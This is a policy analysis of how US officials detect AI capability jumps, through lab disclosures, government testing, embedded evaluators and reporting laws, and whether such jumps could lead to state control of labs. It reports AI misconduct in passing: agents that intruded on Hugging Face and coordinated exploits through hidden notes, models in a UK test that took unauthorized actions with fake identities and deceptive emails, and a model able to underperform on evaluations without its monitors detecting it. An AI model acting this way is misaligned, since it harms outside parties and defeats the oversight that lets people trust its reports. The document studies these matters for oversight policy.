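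The bills are hard to trace to any one demonstration. By December, members of Congress had heard about Mythos Preview, the Fable 5 ban, METR's report and the labs' own warnings. The idea of limiting the pace was also older than METR's findings. The AI Futures Project had published "How to pace the US frontier", which proposed ways to slow American labs, on 5 August. As policy-window theory would predict, specialists had prepared a remedy before most politicians were looking for one. A discussion draft shows that the idea has reached Congress, but gives little indication of whether it will become law.

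### Could gradual progress cause a shock?

People who doubt that a capability jump will lead to state control can cite automated research as their best case. If models take over a little more of the work each month, there may be no single month that alarms anyone. TasteVal shows how this could happen. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, slightly below the best experts, and Opus 5.5 later scored 2.3. AI passed the experts on this test somewhere between those two scores, but the crossing appears only as a point on a rising line.

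The early signs were also ambiguous. In spring 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an acceleration might have begun but it was too early to tell. Mythos Preview was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in computing power might have explained it. An official who demanded action on that evidence could easily have looked foolish a few months later.

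Supporters can reply that officials do not need a sudden event if someone has set a threshold in advance. The Cairo Review essay includes autonomous research among the thresholds that could lead to closer state control. Anthropic has its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed that threshold.

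However, Anthropic's public report in August had described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was slightly below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. When estimates are this close to a threshold of two, a company and an evaluator can honestly disagree about whether the company has crossed it, and officials would get a technical argument instead of the clear signal they needed.

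Officials might also miss most of the acceleration in AI research if they set the threshold at a lab with no human researchers. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and criticized the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The best evidence for the reply is the reaction to METR's November report. Progress inside Anthropic had presumably sped up over many months, but people outside learned of it all at once. Forecasters who studied the subject full-time changed their expectations by a year or more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) brought an Associated Press story about the news to a general audience the same day. A gradual change can therefore shock outsiders who see it only at long intervals.

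No comparable reaction from the White House had become public by early December. A published estimate may surprise specialists without prompting officials to act, especially if it is presented as very uncertain. Faster research could still prompt them to act through its results, since they did react to Mythos Preview's hacking skills and to the labs' discoveries in cryptography. If research continues to accelerate, such results should come more often. The government might then restrict one dangerous skill after another without restricting the research process that produces them.

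### Would a government still need the labs' staff?

In June 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen described limits on governments' power over AI labs. Andrew Curran, who writes about AI, replied that automated researchers would remove the state's dependence on lab staff. If Curran is right, automated AI research, the capability hardest for officials to notice, would make a state takeover more practical.

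For now, a government that seized a lab would depend on its researchers. It could take the chips and model weights, but it could not easily make the researchers stay and do good work. If many left, the seized model would soon fall behind. At the pace METR estimates, a rival lab would make as much progress in the following year as labs used to make in two. The same worry about losing engineers gives Beijing a reason to steer its labs instead of nationalizing them.

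Automated researchers would weaken this obstacle, since model weights cannot resign or move abroad. The evidence so far only partly supports Curran's argument. Opus 5.5 can design experiments more efficiently than experts when given a clear problem. Favaro and Clark wrote in June that people at Anthropic still supplied the goals but no longer had to supply the method. A government that took over a lab in late 2026 would still have needed people to choose the goals, judge unclear results and run the largest training jobs.

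Staff would still have value even alongside the superhuman AI researcher in the November forecast. The definition compares AI without people to people without AI, so a company could prefer the AI and still do better with both. A government that drove the staff away might therefore have a working research programme but fall behind a rival that had kept its people.

The state would also need people it trusted to check the AI's work. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers intend. Much of the expertise for detecting misalignment is in the labs. A seized model might also refuse some of the work the government wanted. Opus 5.5 and another Claude model refused one of TasteVal's eight tasks. The government would have to retrain a model to do work it had been trained to refuse, probably with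 help from people who knew how the lab had built it.

Staff are also only one obstacle to a takeover. A lab depends on cloud companies for chips and data centres, and on customers for revenue. Automating research would not remove those dependencies or the legal obstacles. Curran's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the staff obstacle than as a prediction of nationalization.

Automation may matter more for bargaining between labs and the government. In 2026 a lab could resist a threat of takeover partly because officials knew that its researchers might leave. If the government could keep most of the research going without them, the threat would be more credible, and the lab might accept stricter conditions to avoid a takeover. Automation could therefore move a lab towards state direction of its work (step 5 on the scale) while it remained privately owned. The lab's managers would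 also depend less on their staff, so employees who objected to a deal with the government would have less power to stop it.

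## How officials learn of a capability jump

The first evidence of almost any jump in AI capability, including faster AI research, appears inside the labs. Officials have to be told about it or find it themselves. In 1949, American officials detected the first Soviet atomic test even though the Soviet Union was keeping it secret.

### Fallout from the Soviet bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb without announcing it. EBSCO's *First Soviet Nuclear Weapon Test* dates the first American evidence to 3 September, when a specially equipped Air Force plane picked up radioactive debris near Siberia. Tracerlab, a private company, and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos confirmed that the debris came from an atomic explosion. Other scientists found fallout in rainwater, as Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recount in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996). A panel chaired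 by Vannevar Bush reviewed the results, and President Truman told the public about the test on 23 September, 25 days after it took place.

Forecasts of the Soviet bomb had been much worse than the detection of it. In 1947 Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Manhattan Project and its Los Alamos laboratory, thought the Soviet Union was a decade from a bomb. According to *CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, an intelligence estimate of October 1946 expected one between 1950 and 1953, and analysts hardly changed it until the test. In 1948 and 1949 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

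The detection network existed partly because Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor" and began asking about detection in April 1947. According to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, an interim version was running routinely only by spring 1949, a few months before the first Soviet atomic test. Officials who trusted the forecasts could easily have delayed the network.

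The network that detected the Soviet nuclear test in 1949 relied on radioactive atoms that the wind carried abroad. Training an AI model leaves no such trace. From outside, a data centre training a model that can break into banks looks much like one training a model that writes advertisements. But the 1949 network could detect only a finished bomb, not the years of work behind it, a weakness that testing AI models before release is meant to avoid.

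### What companies tell officials

The labs' own disclosures were the most important source in 2026. Officials heard about Claude Mythos Preview about a week before the public did, and about the weaknesses in encryption months before. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Claude Fable 5 went offline (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). A lab can explain its model within hours and better than anyone else, but its managers choose what to disclose and when.

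When labs report their capabilities, they may leave out models that only their own staff use. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) proposes that the president survey the labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those in internal use. The Defense Production Act already allows surveys of industry, and the government could keep the answers confidential. If a jump could come at any time, a quarterly survey would detect it about six weeks late on average. That would be a considerable improvement, though officials would still depend on what the labs reported.

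A lab also can't report what it hasn't noticed. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software, acknowledged an intrusion by AI agents that OpenAI had been running in a security test. OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour to early May, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The agents had struggled with their assigned tasks and begun leaving one another notes in an internal software repository, which they later used to share partial exploits and divide up the work. If nobody at OpenAI saw this in May, no duty to report would have alerted officials then.

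Other companies can fill some of these gaps. They may be victims, like Hugging Face, or customers and investors, like Amazon, whose chief executive told officials about the Fable 5 jailbreak. An outside company has less reason to protect the lab's reputation, but it sees only the product it can use or the damage it has suffered. It may also compete with the lab.

Officials then have to judge how serious the warning is, which went badly in the Fable 5 case. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first measure, because weaker models found the same flaws.

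### Government testers

CAISI's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let officials examine a model before its public release. When the last three signed in May, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* noted that officials were not blocking releases.

Three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the NSA and CAISI could use the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA helps protect civilian infrastructure such as hospitals and water plants, whose vulnerability had alarmed Vice President Vance.

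Test results may also stay within a few offices. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd argued that CAISI's public tests of DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese software. If the reports were right, Congress and outside researchers were losing information about frontier models while the White House was getting more of it.

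Testers can discover things nobody was looking for. In July Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for hacking tests and switched off important safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. Some customers already had access to both models by then.

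Failing to find a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than finding one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without its monitors detecting it. Researchers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so this doesn't show that it would evade them on its own. Still, officials can't treat a low score as proof that an ability is missing.

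### Early access since August

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House announced on 3 August that it had met the June order's deadline for a voluntary early-access framework. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The next day it briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and they accepted the framework.

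From press reports and an unnamed source, Nolan pieced together its main terms:

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, though neither phrase has a clear definition.
- A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close to the final product as possible.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.
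- Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, seem to be left out.

Officials who test a nearly finished model learn what its users will get, but they have little warning. If a lab's staff use a model for four months before its release, a 30-day review begins when they have already had it for three. The NSA can download a Chinese open model without anyone's permission, but because of the open-weight exclusion, an American one may reach the public before officials have tested it, and nobody can recall its weights afterwards.

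The framework may partly cover internal use. Axios reported that the government would hold submitted models in high-security environments and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the lab's own staff, but it could equally mean government employees, since the White House order requires protection against insiders who might misuse a model. In that case, a lab could keep using its model freely throughout the review.

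Labs also have limited control over the classified tests. They can refuse to hand over a model, but the NSA's director decides whether it counts as a "covered frontier model", and officials need not tell the developer the result. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute wrote, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label" (quoted by Breaking Defense, 2026). Labs have more control over unreleased models, since the NSA can get released ones without their help.

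The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models". According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), Kosiba did not identify the participating companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased system.

GPT-6 Astra was the first prominent model released after the framework was ready. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on OpenAI's scale for hacking ability. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

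The US government was among the few testers with full access to these abilities, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026). OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, with its strongest hacking functions restricted. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the model had gone through the standard testing process with the government and that the government had asked for no changes. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra* relays this and expresses doubt that the government's testers understood what they saw.

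If Brockman is right, early access worked roughly as the order intended. Officials saw a model with alarming abilities before its release, and the release went ahead. It is unclear whether they used the 30-day review or an older agreement.

Critics object mostly to the secrecy. A lawsuit over the framework followed in September, amid allegations that it could hide corruption (Hale 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the labs. This would take longer but give officials a second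 opinion without making the tests public.

### The NSA's unpublicized reviews

The public record may also leave out some of the government's strictest decisions. In December VandeHei reported in Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know and sometimes delays them. He wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", and he compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He also thought the NSA's hidden role had almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead the administration's AI task force.

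The article does not name the models or say on what authority anyone rejected them. Some may be Mythos Preview, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, which officials had already restricted by then. If officials rejected a model before the public knew it existed, that would be new, and it would amount to compulsory review in practice, although the June order expressly creates no such power.

An earlier report makes VandeHei's account more believable. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cited sources who said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn against releasing GPT-5.6 without government approval. OpenAI had described its limited release as voluntary. A few such calls could stop a release without leaving any public order. But VandeHei's account is a single report without names or dates, so it can't establish how often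 this happens.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Some labs now let outside researchers work almost as employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had this kind of access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

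These researchers can see what government testers of a finished model usually can't, such as changes in the speed of research or a model that staff have used for weeks. After 11 weeks of work with this kind of access, METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. But the researchers cover only two companies, at the companies' invitation. They also have less power than the bank examiners they are compared to, who work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. METR can only publish, and officials may learn its conclusions on the same day as everyone else.

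### Duties to report

Laws can force a lab to tell officials things it would rather keep private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

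Both deadlines run from when a company discovers an incident, so neither would have exposed the OpenAI agents' notes in May if nobody had noticed them. The laws also concern incidents, so a company need not report that a model has suddenly become much better at hacking unless something goes wrong. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

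State agencies receive these reports and would have to pass a warning on to Washington. Fifteen days is also a long time in a fast-moving case. The government shut down Fable 5, for example, three days after its launch.

### Leaks, foreign labs and public releases

An employee or journalist can reveal something that both the lab and the government want to hide. California's law protects whistleblowers, which makes disclosure less risky for staff. But leaks are an unreliable source of early warning for officials. The leaks of 2026 mostly told the public what officials already knew. The Information published Altman's memo about GPT-5.6 after the White House had seen the model's abilities. The labs' discoveries about encryption stayed secret for months, even though several companies and agencies knew about them.

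Officials have to rely on intelligence agencies to learn what foreign labs can do. The agencies can track chip purchases and new data centres, and perhaps intercept messages, but counting chips can miss a more efficient method. DeepSeek's V3, which took far less computing power than Biden's order made reportable, would not have stood out much. There is no public account of how much American intelligence knew about R1 before its release. Analysts can also misjudge a rival they watch closely, as they did before the Soviet atomic test of 1949, and secrecy makes such mistakes hard for outsiders to correct.

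A public release is the surest way for officials to learn of an advance, but usually also the slowest. Even a release may reveal only part of what a model can do. Safeguards hid most of Mythos 5's hacking ability from users of Fable 5, and Astra's public version is similarly limited. An open-weight release reveals more, but officials can no longer restrict access after it.

### Delays in 2026

The table compares when labs and officials learned of an advance or a failed safeguard with when the state acted.

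| Case | The lab knew | Officials knew | The state acted | Delay after officials knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | By about 31 March | Informal limit by early May; executive order on 2 June | About five weeks, then nine |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | Between 9 and 11 June | 11 June | Export controls on 12 June | About one day |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Before 12 June | Asked for a limited release by 25 June | Unknown |
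| Weaknesses in encryption | Unknown | Summer; exact date unknown | Asked for a pause, reportedly by October | Unknown; possibly months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Suspected by 7 August | By 1 September; exact date unknown | No known restriction | None to measure |
| Faster research at Anthropic | By August | Early November at the latest | None by early December | At least a month without action |

The column for the labs has the most gaps. In four of the six cases, nobody outside the lab can calculate how long it knew about the jump before it told officials. A reporting law could shorten this delay more than any other.

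Officials knew about Mythos Preview before its release and then spent weeks arguing over what to do, so late detection does not explain their slow response. In April, an agreed plan for acting on a warning would have helped them more than an earlier warning.

### Would better visibility prevent a takeover?

Officials who learn of a jump in advance can choose a milder measure than officials who are surprised by it. They knew about GPT-5.6 before its release and asked OpenAI to release it first to about 20 partners. They learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak after the launch, when the quickest remedy was to withdraw the model from everyone. By September they had reportedly let Astra go ahead unchanged, although OpenAI considered it better at hacking than any of its earlier models. This suggests that familiarity can make officials calmer.

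The comparison has several weaknesses. Commerce Department testers had approved Fable 5 before its launch, so officials had seen the model but missed the jailbreak. OpenAI also had better relations with the White House than Anthropic did, and companies had five months to repair their software before September.

Better information can also give a government reasons to intervene. The Trump administration asked for a pause in code-breaking research after the labs had privately told the NSA and CAISI about their progress. Officials would not have asked if they had known less. In 1949, Truman learned of the Soviet atomic test before the public did, but the news was no less alarming, and it led him to expand the production of bomb material and approve work on the hydrogen bomb.

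Testing models also gives a government expertise it would need to run a lab. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic agreed to place technical staff alongside government evaluators, who will probably learn some of what the company knows. But officials who can test a model for dangerous abilities may not know how to train its successor. For now, testing seems to prepare them better for limiting releases than for running a lab themselves.

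Policy exercises could test the effect of warning by giving two groups of officials the same crisis with different amounts of notice. Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and AI companies, does not make that comparison. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games over four years. It reports that unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically and that company and national interests were hard to align. These findings rest on the facilitators' observations, and players who nationalize a company in the game do not have to compensate its shareholders or keep its engineers.

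A government that uses the models it tests may also want more control to protect its access to them. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, according to Defense One. An agency that depended on such a model to defend military networks might want a guarantee that no company or other department could cut it off. Buying AI from several suppliers is a cheaper solution than ownership, and a national security directive of June 2026 instructs agencies to do this so that they never depend on a single lab.
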